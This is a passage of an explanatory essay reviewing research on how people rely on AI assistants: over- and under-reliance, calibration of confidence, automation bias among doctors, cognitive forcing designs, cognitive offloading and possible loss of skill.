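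Someone who always follows the weaker assistant accepts 20 wrong answers. Only 14 of these make the outcome worse, because the person would have been wrong on the other 6 anyway. Someone who never follows this assistant under-relies 24 times.

To score more than 80, the person has to overrule the assistant sometimes and be right in more than half of those cases. If they overrule it on 10 of the 14 decisions where only they are right, and on 4 of the 24 where only the assistant is right, they score 86. If they overrule it on half of each group, as they would on average by tossing a coin, they score 75.

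Compared with always following the better assistant, choosing perfectly when to follow it adds only 1.4 points of accuracy, while always ignoring it loses 28. When the person and this assistant disagree, the assistant is right 21 times as often as the person, compared with 1.7 times for the weaker assistant. The person would need very strong grounds for overruling the better assistant. So as assistants improve at a given task, under-reliance comes to cause more mistakes than over-reliance, although 1.4 mistakes in every 100 would still be worth catching if the decisions were about cancer.

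In practice, a person's errors and an assistant's are rarely independent, because questions that are hard for one are often hard for the other. If the person were wrong on all 20 of the questions the weaker assistant missed, they would score only 80 even if they always chose the better answer.

### Why users need to know both accuracies

If the person gets a certain kind of question right 75% of the time and the assistant gets it right 80% of the time, the person should follow the assistant when they disagree. The odds that the assistant is the one who is right are then 0.80 × 0.25 to 0.75 × 0.20, or 4 to 3. In general, the person should side with whichever of them is more often right on that kind of question.

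People can make the wrong choice if they misjudge either their own accuracy or the assistant's. People who think they are right 90% of the time, but are actually right 75% of the time, will overrule the assistant and under-rely. People who think the assistant is right 95% of the time, on a topic where it is right 60% of the time, will over-rely. If they overrate themselves and the assistant equally, they will still make the right choice, but they will be too confident in the result.

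In the example, a person who knows only the two averages can score 80 by following the assistant every time. Getting closer to 94 requires metacognitive sensitivity as well as calibration, because the person has to recognise which particular answers, their own or the assistant's, are unusually likely to be right.

### Who gains from an AI's advice

Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, tested whether people gain more from AI when they know how accurate they are. The 732 participants looked at 160 photographs of faces and gave the probability that each person was over 21. For half of the photographs, 493 of the participants also saw an estimate from an image-recognition model. The researchers told this group that the model was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best. It was more accurate than about 94% of people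 working alone.

The estimates raised accuracy by 6.9 points, from 65.5%, but 68% of the people who saw them were less accurate than if they had copied every estimate. When working alone, about 80% of people were overconfident, and average confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 points.

Caplin and colleagues measured each person's ability and calibration on photographs without the model's estimates, then looked at how much the estimates helped on the others. Their regression implies the following gains in accuracy, in percentage points, for people one standard deviation above or below average on each measure:

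| | Poorly calibrated | Well calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Low ability | 7.0 | 9.7 |
| High ability | 2.7 | 5.4 |

*Management Science* published the study in 2026. Ability made a larger difference to how much people benefited from AI than calibration did, though calibration's effect was also clear. INFORMS's press release, *Want to Improve Worker Performance With AI?* (2026), instead presents self-awareness as what determines who benefits most.

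The direction of people's miscalibration also affected which mistakes they made. Less confident people lost more on photographs where the AI was wrong, which suggests over-reliance, while more confident people lost more where it was right, which suggests under-reliance. Most people were overconfident, so under-reliance was probably the main problem.

Caplin and colleagues estimate that the AI narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker performers by 34%, and that it would have narrowed it by 61% if everyone had been perfectly calibrated. The second figure is a projection, because the researchers did not change anyone's calibration. Well-calibrated people may differ in other ways that help them use advice, such as how carefully they work. Scores on a short intelligence test did not explain the result.

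*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) also concluded that people who overestimate their performance under-rely on AI, but on weaker evidence. In the experiment, 249 people answered logical reasoning questions alone, then saw an AI's suggestion and could change their answer. The AI was right on four of every six questions. After the first six, people guessed how many they had got right. Those who guessed too high had switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for those who guessed correctly.

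The same six answers went into both measures, so rejecting good advice can by itself make someone count as overestimating their performance. Suppose two people each guess that they got four right. One accepts a good suggestion and does get four. The other rejects it, gets three, and is counted as having overestimated.

If overestimators were simply too sure of themselves, they should also have been better than others at sticking to a right answer when the AI suggested a wrong one. They were not. They kept their right answer 27% of the time, compared with 41% for people who guessed their score correctly. (This comparison is rough, because each person had seen only two wrong suggestions.)

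He and colleagues then gave some participants a short tutorial in which they answered four more questions, saw the correct answers and read explanations of their mistakes. Among the 87 people who had misjudged their first score, the average error in their guesses fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. Those who had overestimated themselves scored slightly better on the next six questions, rising from 46% to 51%, while the scores of those who had underestimated themselves fell from 73% to 55%.

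He et al. suggest that the tutorial may have made participants who underestimated their first score feel superior to the AI. Regression to the mean is a simpler explanation, since many of them had probably been lucky the first time. The researchers found no reliable difference in accuracy or reliance between all participants who had the tutorial and all those who did not.

The photograph experiment avoids the first of these problems because it measured calibration on one set of photographs and the benefit of AI on another. It is therefore the better evidence that knowing one's own accuracy helps people benefit from AI.

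### What explanations tell users

Users also need to know how likely the assistant's answer is to be right. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the probability of the one it chooses is a fair guide to whether it is correct. But users normally see only the answer and an explanation, without these probabilities.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared how well models and their users can tell the models' right answers from wrong ones. People read a question with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78. People's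 estimates had an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. People who said they knew the subject well did no better.

People also generally overrated the models, as in the LSAT experiments. The size of this error is a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. The difference in AUC is more informative, because people and models judged the same answers.

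In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. Long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. Others stated only the model's confidence. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which answers were right. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the model's confidence.

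The wording of an answer helped more than its length. People rated answers that began "I am not sure" lower than those that began "I am sure". When the researchers analysed only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people were better calibrated and had a higher AUC.

However, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. They were better at telling which of the model's answers were doubtful, but didn't know enough to replace them. Across these experiments, when people overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. Honest expressions of doubt are more useful to someone who knows the subject or can look up the answer.

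### How well models' stated confidence tracks their accuracy

A user can ask an assistant how sure it is. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked this of 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

That average combines errors in both directions. The models were overconfident on hard logic problems and mostly underconfident on easier science and reading questions. In one test, the models guessed the age at which a person would die and gave the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. For a margin of one year, they gave 34% on average, but the true figure is below 10%, based on official life tables. Users who rely on a model's stated confidence to warn them of errors are therefore least likely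 to be warned on the hardest questions.

Models trained to reason step by step were much better calibrated on the lifespan test. Their average confidence was 53.5% and their average score 54.2%, while the other models averaged 66.5% and 52.8%. The reasoning models' overconfidence also rose less with difficulty. This is encouraging for users of current assistants, most of which reason in this way, but the study included no model from 2026.

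The way a user asks about an answer affects a model's confidence in it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six freely downloadable models by giving them a question with an answer and asking how likely the answer was to be right. The answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. The models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own, by 16 to 27 points on average, depending on how the researchers measured confidence.

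"Are you sure?" is therefore a poor question to ask an assistant about an answer it has just given. In this experiment, pasting the answer in as if it were one's own produced better-calibrated ratings. Part of the improvement probably came from lower ratings, which help when a model is overconfident but could make calibration worse when it is underconfident.

The same study compared each model before and after the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. This training raised accuracy by about 4 points but made calibration considerably worse. The models were fairly small (the largest was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1), so the result may not hold for the leading commercial assistants.

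### Doctors and wrong advice

Over-reliance is a particular concern in medicine, where researchers often call it automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the main experiments.

In a 2023 study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

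These gaps overstate the harm because they compare readings made with wrong suggestions to readings made with right ones, which presumably helped, rather than to unaided readings. Wrong suggestions were also far more common than they would be from a system in clinical use. But the gaps show that experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled.

In a smaller experiment that did include unaided reading, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to flag, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. They seem to have taken the absence of a prompt as a sign that nothing was wrong. The exact figures are uncertain with only ten readers, but the drop is worrying because a missing prompt gives a reader nothing to examine and reject.

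Doctors may be no more vulnerable to bad advice from AI than from human experts. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

Teaching doctors about AI doesn't eliminate the problem either. A trial first released in 2025 recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's advice. One group received advice with serious errors in three of the cases, and its members reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no group of untrained physicians, so the course may still have reduced the effect.

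The best-known trial of a language model in diagnosis, from 2024, may show under-reliance. It randomly assigned 50 doctors to work through difficult written cases either with their usual reference sources or with those sources and GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 26 of the doctors were fully qualified and 24 were in training, and they had an hour for up to six cases. Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, those without it had 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The true effect of giving doctors GPT-4 could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8.

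The doctors would apparently have scored much higher by handing in GPT-4's answers. Under-reliance is a plausible explanation, but the trial did not establish it, because it didn't measure how often doctors rejected a correct suggestion. Some may have asked GPT-4 poor questions and never seen its best answers. The scoring also gave credit for listing the findings for and against each diagnosis, which a language model does readily and a doctor with ten minutes per case may not.

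Later trials are somewhat more favourable. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance on patient-care tasks, and other work suggesting larger gains when doctors have had AI training or work more collaboratively with the model. Its own experiment, which gave doctors spoken suggestions while they questioned a simulated patient, also found signs of over-reliance.

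*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in ordinary care, compared the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's help with those of doctors who had not. The notes should have differed if doctors were adopting the chatbot's assessments, but a statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets apart. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, though it doesn't show what doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

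An assistant can bring a large overall benefit even if its users sometimes over-rely on it. Sánchez also describes the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme to AI-supported reading or to the standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and produced no more false alarms. Readers probably missed some cancers because the AI missed them, but the AI helped them find more cancers than it caused them to miss.

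### Making people think before they accept

If people accept wrong answers because they don't stop to think, designers can try adding cognitive forcing functions, which are features that interrupt a quick decision. Examples include the checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" that some hospitals use. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of these features in an experiment with 199 people. One showed the AI's suggestion only if people clicked for it, another made them give their own answer first, and the third made them wait 30 seconds for it.

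Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. The researchers compared the forcing designs with two ordinary ones, which showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and with no AI.

| | No AI | AI, ordinary designs | AI, forcing designs |
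|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Designs that forced people to think reduced over-reliance, but people using them still did much worse on questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging from the figures, accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% with the ordinary designs to 67% with the forcing designs. The forcing designs seem to have replaced some over-reliance with under-reliance.

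Participants also found the forcing designs more complex to use. They rated them slightly lower on trust and on how much they would like to use them, though these differences could be due to chance. Across all the designs, people who liked and trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong, so a company that chooses a design by user ratings may pick one that encourages over-reliance.

Buçinca and colleagues also compared people who enjoy effortful thinking with people who enjoy it less, to see whether the designs helped one group more. On the harder test, which involved finding both the ingredient to remove and its best replacement, only people who enjoy effortful thinking clearly improved when the AI was wrong. On the easier test, which involved finding only the ingredient to remove, both groups improved by similar amounts.

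Later work suggests that forcing functions are only a partial solution. In He and colleagues' experiment, every participant had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, but they still averaged 57%, when following the AI every time would have given them 67%. Liu, Zhou and colleagues list under-reliance and extra mental effort as known drawbacks of forcing functions, and suggest that software should interrupt only users who show signs of over-relying.

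Liu and colleagues looked for signs of over-reliance by recording how 77 people worked with a version of GPT-4 whose answers contained deliberate errors. The tasks were solving a quiz, summarising an article and planning a trip. People who over-relied tended to skip the initial reading and copy whole passages. Some asked a follow-up question about a doubtful claim and then accepted it anyway. People who relied less read the task carefully first and edited what they pasted. The study did not test software that acts on these signs, so it is unknown whether well-timed interruptions would avoid the drawbacks.

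### Whether an answer is worth checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that over-reliance is often a choice, rather than the lapse in thinking that forcing functions are meant to correct. In their account, people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain. If checking an explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, many will skip it. This would explain why earlier experiments generally found that explanations did not reduce over-reliance.

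In five studies, 731 people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. On small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. On the largest mazes it reduced over-reliance, presumably because tracing a line is much easier than solving a big maze.

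The other studies also supported the account. Explanations that took less effort to follow reduced over-reliance more. A list of directions in words ("left, up, right") takes more effort than a highlighted route, because people have to match each step to the maze. People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them more money.

Explanations are easier to check in mazes than in many other tasks. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the route carefully would see the mistake. A language model's explanation of a wrong answer may be fluent throughout, which fits the finding that longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Explanations are more likely to help when they include something the user can test, such as a calculation or a quotation from a source.

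Sánchez suggests that a similar difference may explain why AI has helped more with mammograms than with diagnosis. A radiologist can check a flagged spot by looking at it, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this directly.

If people do weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, they should check less as assistants improve. Suppose the person in the earlier example has already answered alone and spends one minute on each disagreement, which is enough to find out who is right. With the assistant that gets 80 right, they spend 38 minutes and catch 14 mistakes, or just under 3 minutes per mistake. With the one that gets 98 right, they spend about 31 minutes and catch 1.4, or 22 minutes per mistake. Spending 22 minutes to catch a mistake is worthwhile for cancer diagnoses but probably not for dinner recipes. Someone who accepts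 the recipes unchecked will occasionally over-rely, but this doesn't mean they were wrong not to check.

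## Deciding what to hand over to an assistant

People have to decide whether to ask an assistant for an answer before they can decide whether to check it. Psychologists treat asking as a case of cognitive offloading. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines the term as using physical action to change how much information a person must process to do a task, so that it takes less mental work. Examples include tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder. Typing a question into ChatGPT also fits the definition.

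### The same request with different goals

Suppose a chemist needs one result from a paper in Japanese and asks an assistant to translate it. A student of Japanese, who has to translate the same paper as an exercise, makes the same request. Both get the same translation, but only the student has lost something, because translating was the point of the exercise. For the chemist it was incidental. (If the chemist is about to take a job in Osaka, the practice might have been worth having after all.)

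It also matters how much of the work a person hands over. A student who is stuck on one verb form while translating a sentence can ask about that form and then translate the rest. If they ask for the full translation instead, the assistant does the work for them. Asking for the complete answer like this is called answer offloading. How much help is too much depends on the exercise, since explaining the verb form would also replace the student's work if the exercise was about verb forms.

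People can still learn from a complete answer if they study it. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) describes a man who had ChatGPT improve an important email and then worked through its corrections one by one. He said that his later emails needed less correction.

### What a person has to weigh

Offloading is a form of metacognitive control, because people act on a judgement of how well they would do alone. Let *p* be the chance that they get the task right alone, *q* the chance that they get it right with the assistant, and *V* the value of a right result. Let *S* be the time and effort they save, and *L* the later cost of missing the practice. Handing the task over is worthwhile if

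(*q* − *p*)*V* + *S* > *L*

with everything in the same unit, such as minutes.

Suppose a right answer to a statistics problem is worth 30 minutes of someone's time. They have a 60% chance of getting it right alone and a 90% chance with the assistant, which also saves them 10 minutes. The left side is then 0.3 × 30 + 10 = 19 minutes. Someone who will never do such a problem again should use the assistant. A student who would need 25 extra minutes of revision to make up for the missed practice should do it alone. *L* can also be negative, if studying the assistant's answer teaches more than struggling with the problem would.

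In practice, people have to estimate most of these quantities from poor evidence:

| | What people can observe at the time | What they can't observe |
|---|---|---|
| Time and effort saved | How long their chosen method took and how hard it felt | How the other method would have gone |
| Accuracy with the assistant | How convincing the answer looks | Whether it is right, unless they check |
| Accuracy alone | How confident they feel | Whether that confidence is justified |
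| Later cost to skill | Very little | How they will do when they next work alone |

Of the effects of handing over a task, later skill loss is the hardest to estimate, because it may not appear for weeks and a fluent answer can hide it. *Designing Against Deskilling* points out that learners decide what to offload partly by judging how well they understand the material, so a student who overestimates their understanding may skip practice they need.

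### Confidence as a cause of offloading

Most of the experimental evidence on how people decide what to hand over comes from studies of reminders, which are simpler than assistants. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments in which people drag numbered circles, in order, to the bottom of a box, but have to take certain circles to a different side. They can remember which ones, or set a reminder by moving a circle next to the correct side in advance. A correct move earns 10 points from memory and fewer with a reminder.

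A person who remembers 55% of the circles unaided, and never fails with reminders, earns an average of 5.5 points per circle from memory. They should therefore refuse reminders worth 5 points and accept reminders worth 6. If they think they remember only 40%, they will accept the 5-point reminders, and if they think they remember 70%, they will refuse the 6-point ones. Either mistake loses them an average of half a point per circle.

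People in these experiments consistently choose reminders more often than they should. They also tend to underestimate their memory for things they mean to do, which would help explain the bias. In one experiment, less confident people set more reminders even though confidence was uncorrelated with how well people remembered (r = −0.01).

Confidence seems to affect, as well as predict, whether people set reminders. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (Ngai and Gilbert, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which easier practice and encouraging feedback made people more confident. They then set fewer reminders, although their memory was no better.

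Ngai and Gilbert also tried to correct people's confidence. During practice, people made five predictions of how well they would remember, and after each one learned how well they had done. In two experiments, with 164 and 416 people, this made later predictions more accurate and choices about reminders closer to optimal, but predicting without feedback did not help.

An earlier version of the training improved predictions but left choices unchanged. It offered no money for choosing well, while the later experiments paid a bonus to the top half of scorers. People also use reminders to avoid the effort of remembering, so they may need a reason to act on what they know about themselves. (The later experiments also measured choices more sensitively, which may account for some of the difference.)

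We can't tell from these results whether people use assistants too much or too little, because a reminder almost never fails, while an assistant sometimes gives wrong answers. People in the LSAT experiments also overestimated GPT-4o and probably themselves. Overestimating an assistant would lead people to use it too much, while overestimating themselves would lead them to use it too little.

### The demands of delegating to generative AI

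Using an assistant well takes more than choosing between one's own memory and a reminder. *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues, 2024) compares the user of a generative AI system, which produces text, images or code on request, to a manager delegating to a team. The manager has to know what they want, break it into tasks they can explain, judge the results and change the plan when it isn't working. They also have to decide whether to delegate at all.

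Writing a prompt requires the first two of these abilities. Someone who drafts an email alone can start with a vague idea and work out what they mean as they write. To get a useful draft from an assistant, they need to know beforehand what the email should do and in what order, such as explain a delay and then ask for feedback.

When an assistant returns a draft email, the user needs what Tankelevitch and colleagues call well-adjusted confidence, which covers both calibration and metacognitive sensitivity. A draft may seem poor because the prompt was unclear, because the assistant is bad at this kind of email, or because the user is wrong about what a good email looks like. Each cause calls for a different response, so a user who always blames the prompt may spend an hour rewording it when they could have written the email in ten minutes.

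Tankelevitch and colleagues use the term "automation strategy" for the decision about whether and how to use AI in one's work. This decision depends on knowing what the assistant can do and comparing one's confidence in working with and without it. It is difficult partly because these systems are so general. A calculator can't help with a letter of condolence, but an assistant will write one, so the user has to decide whether they want it to.

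This framework is built from earlier research, and the paper includes no experiment to test it. The survey by Lee and colleagues, who include several of the same Microsoft researchers, gives it some support. Of the 319 people surveyed, 45 mentioned the extra effort of working out what they needed and putting it into a query. But 48 said the assistant made a complicated task easier by organising it or breaking it into parts. An assistant can therefore take over some of the planning, but the user still has to know the goal.

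### The efficiency-gain illusion

People also use assistants for very small tasks, where the benefit might seem easy to judge. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied this in three experiments with people in the United States, using GPT-4o as the assistant. Each task took less than five minutes without help, and each type of task had an easy and a harder version. Examples included adding 27 and 56, naming an Olympic medallist and summarising a short article in one sentence.

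In the most informative experiment, 600 people predicted how much time and effort the tasks would take alone and with help. Some considered help from AI, and others considered help from another person. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,001 people, some of whom had also made predictions, to do tasks alone or with GPT-4o. People rated mental effort on a seven-point scale.

| | Alone | With AI | Saving |
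|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Actual time | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Predicted effort | 2.66 | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| Actual effort | 2.36 | 1.74 | 0.62 |

Tasks took twice as long with AI as people expected. AI saved 7.5 seconds, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On the easy tasks, people with AI took 10 seconds longer than people without it, which implies a saving of roughly 25 seconds on the harder ones. People expected help from another person to save much less time than AI, about 11 seconds, so they seem to expect AI in particular to be fast.

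People using AI spent most of their time writing the prompt (49 seconds on average) and dealing with the answer (38 seconds). A more accurate model than GPT-4o would probably not reduce this time much, especially since Yu and colleagues had already excluded wrong and low-quality answers. A quicker way to give the assistant the task might save a good deal of time, because 41% of the prompts were copied from the instructions.

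Yu and colleagues conclude that people often use AI when it saves no meaningful time or effort. Their randomised experiment supports the conclusion about time, but AI reduced effort by about a quarter. Someone who asks a chatbot to proofread a sentence because they are tired may therefore be getting what they wanted, even if it takes longer. In the other two experiments, people chose whether to use AI. Those who used it reported slightly more effort than those who didn't, perhaps because people who found the task hard were more likely to use it.

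Yu and colleagues also claim that people use AI more than they realise. In their experiment, 498 people had a chatbot just below the answer box and used it on 47% of tasks. A separate group read descriptions of the tasks and chose AI for 33% of them. For easy tasks, the figures were 38% and 20%. But the second group was asked how they would *prefer* to do each task, not how they actually would. The researchers also counted a single prompt as use, and some people sent one out of curiosity or to check an answer they already had. The gap is therefore weak evidence that people misjudge their own habits.

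### How early use affects later use

Yu and colleagues tested whether experience corrects the mistake about time, and found that using AI early made people use it more later. They had 592 people either do two tasks with AI, do two tasks alone or fill in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks with AI available. People who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had started alone. Starting alone did not reduce AI use compared with filling in the questionnaire, so the difference came from the early use of AI.

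Afterwards, people rated how strongly they agreed that doing the tasks alone was faster. Those who had started with AI agreed less, although working alone generally was faster on these tasks. Their judgement of time saved had therefore got worse, while their judgement of effort showed no clear change.

Yu and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which using AI makes people overestimate its speed, which makes them use it more. The experiment shows that early use led to more use, but not that misjudging the time was the reason. People rated the time after finishing the last tasks, so those who had just chosen AI may have been justifying their choice. They may also have had nothing to compare AI's speed with, since someone who does every task with AI never finds out how long the tasks take without it.

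Habit is another possible reason. Gilbert and colleagues consider people's tendency to stick with their current strategy as a separate cause of offloading. Yu and colleagues accept that this inertia could explain their result. The later tasks followed immediately, so the effect may also fade within the hour. If it does last, timing an occasional task done alone would give people the missing comparison.

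### What workers report about their own thinking

At work, people hand over longer and more varied tasks than these, and researchers can rarely watch them do it. Lee and colleagues instead asked 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week to describe how they had used it. The participants gave 936 examples, including a nurse's leaflet for diabetic patients and a trader's search for new strategies. For each example, they said whether they had thought critically and rated their confidence in the AI, in their own ability to do the task and in their ability to evaluate the AI's output.

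People reported thinking critically in 555 (59%) of the examples. Each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, halved the odds that they reported it, which would lower a 60% chance to about 43%. Each extra point of confidence in their own ability raised the odds by about 30%, and each extra point of confidence in evaluating the output raised them by about 36%.

The reasons people gave included trusting the AI with the task (83 people), thinking the task was trivial (55), and not having time (44), such as a sales representative who had to meet a daily quota. Another 58 had trouble inspecting the answer, often because they didn't know the subject well enough. These groups would need different kinds of help. A warning to "think critically", for example, would do little for someone who can't tell whether a translation is right.

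But asking people whether they thought critically is a poor way to find out whether they did. People who don't notice that they accepted a false claim can't report it, and they may sincerely describe a quick read as careful checking, so the survey is least reliable for those who are worst at monitoring their own thinking. Lee and colleagues had also explained critical thinking to participants with examples such as checking the tone of an email or the accuracy of code. Participants who answered "no" may often have meant that they didn't check the output, even if they had thought hard about what to ask for.

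Not checking can also be reasonable, as with the dinner recipes above. Lee and colleagues did not measure whether the AI's answers were correct or whether people's confidence was justified, so their results don't show whether people relied on the AI too much or delegated sensibly.

The survey also found that most people thought AI reduced the effort of critical thinking. The share of examples in which they reported less effort ranged from 55% for evaluating to 79% for understanding and organising ideas. Lee and colleagues suggest that people may have done the same thinking more easily, left it to the AI or done less of it. Some answers also suggested that people had confused less effort on the whole task with less effort on critical thinking.

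Only some of these explanations are worrying, and the survey doesn't show which ones apply. It also doesn't compare how the same people work with and without AI, and Lee and colleagues say it does not establish causation. It is better evidence of when people feel they need to check than of how AI affects their ability to think. Planting errors in the AI's output, as Liu, Zhou and colleagues did in the study of over-reliance described above, would show how much people actually check.

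### Metacognitive laziness

In *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness*, Fan, Tang and colleagues (2024) proposed the term "metacognitive laziness" for a more serious problem, in which learners depend on AI, leave it to regulate their thinking and no longer connect their own monitoring and planning closely to the task. A student who asks an assistant to fix a paragraph hands over some of the writing, but if they also let it decide what is wrong with the essay, what to do next and when to stop, they are no longer in control of their work.

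The evidence comes from a 2023 experiment with 117 university students writing in English, their second language. They spent two hours reading about education and writing an essay on its future, then an hour revising it. For the revision, the researchers randomly assigned each student GPT-4 through a chat window, a human writing expert to chat with, a set of automated checking tools, or no extra help. The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to give advice and not to write the essay, but some students still copied sentences from its replies.

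Software recorded clicks, page views and keystrokes, and the researchers sorted these into types of activity. For example, opening the instructions or marking criteria counted as "orientation", an attempt to understand what the task required. Students with AI did more of this than students without help, whereas one might expect them to do less if AI had made them metacognitively lazy. The two groups did not differ in monitoring or planning. Evaluation increased only among students with the checking tools, which led them through the marking criteria.

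The claim of laziness is based instead on the order of students' activities. Fan and colleagues calculated how likely students were to move from one activity to another. Students with AI often went back and forth between revising, evaluating and using ChatGPT. Unaided students more often moved from revising to the reading materials or the instructions, and students with the human expert moved more often between the instructions and evaluation. The researchers highlighted differences of more than 10 percentage points, a rule of thumb rather than a statistical test.

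The method itself produces part of the difference between the AI group and the unaided students. The chances of moving from one activity to each of the others add up to 100%, and unaided students had no one to consult. When the AI group turned to ChatGPT, the share of their moves to other activities therefore fell. The software also can't detect the thinking that goes into a chat. A student who asks "Have I covered all three topics?" is evaluating their essay, but the software records the exchange as contact with the assistant.

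The comparison with the human expert is fairer, since both groups could ask for help. It suggests that the expert's advice prompted students to return to the task, while students using ChatGPT were more likely to keep going back and forth with it. This pattern would be concerning if it lasted, but the experiment covered a single hour of revision and can't show that a habit formed.

The students with ChatGPT improved their essays by about two points more than any other group, but the groups did not differ clearly in motivation or in what they learned about the topic. Fan and colleagues treat this result as a warning, though it is equally consistent with the ChatGPT group getting useful editing help and learning as much from the reading as everyone else. The researchers acknowledge that they had no targeted measure of metacognitive laziness.

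The experiment did not vary how often students used AI, and it found no difference in intrinsic motivation. Yet *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) cites what appears to be this experiment as an indication that frequent AI use can foster metacognitive laziness, and that handing over metacognitive work can reduce intrinsic motivation.

In *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026) collected 937 papers and suggest an "efficiency-atrophy paradox", in which digital tools improve performance now but may make people worse at thinking without them later. They searched only for papers about harms and did not assess the quality of each study, so the review can't show whether the harms outweigh the benefits. Only 21 of the 584 empirical papers concern AI, and these rely overwhelmingly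 on self-reports. The review also includes older syntheses which found that digital media's overall effect on cognitive performance is often trivial, and that people have greatly exaggerated the danger of "digital dementia".

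## Whether people learn less when an assistant helps

Researchers can measure whether people learn less with an assistant's help by testing them without it. People can't easily notice the loss themselves, and surveys about how they work don't detect it either. The results so far conflict. School students who practised maths with a chatbot did worse in the exam that followed, and software developers who learned a new tool with an assistant understood it less well. But physics students learned more from an AI tutor than in class, and customer-service agents seem to have kept some of what they learned from an assistant's suggestions.

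Most of this research is about people who are still learning, so the possible harm is that they fail to acquire a skill. A student who copies answers throughout an algebra course, for example, may never learn algebra. An accountant who stops doing calculations by hand may instead get worse at a skill they already had, which is called deskilling. Studies of experienced doctors who began using AI in colonoscopies are about deskilling.

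How well people perform with an assistant is a poor guide to how much they have learned. Suppose two students can each solve 4 problems out of 10 alone and 9 with an assistant. After a month of practice, one can solve 7 alone and the other still only 4, but both still solve 9 with the assistant, so only an unaided test would show the difference.

### Why effort helps people learn

People usually remember something better after recalling it than after rereading it. In a typical experiment, some people read a passage twice, while others read it once and then write down what they remember. The rereaders often do better in a test a few minutes later, but those who wrote from memory remember more after a week. Solving a problem also involves recall, because the solver has to think of a suitable method and then apply it. A student who reads "use the quadratic formula here" only practises applying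 the method.

Getting stuck halfway through a proof is useful too, because it shows a student which step to study.

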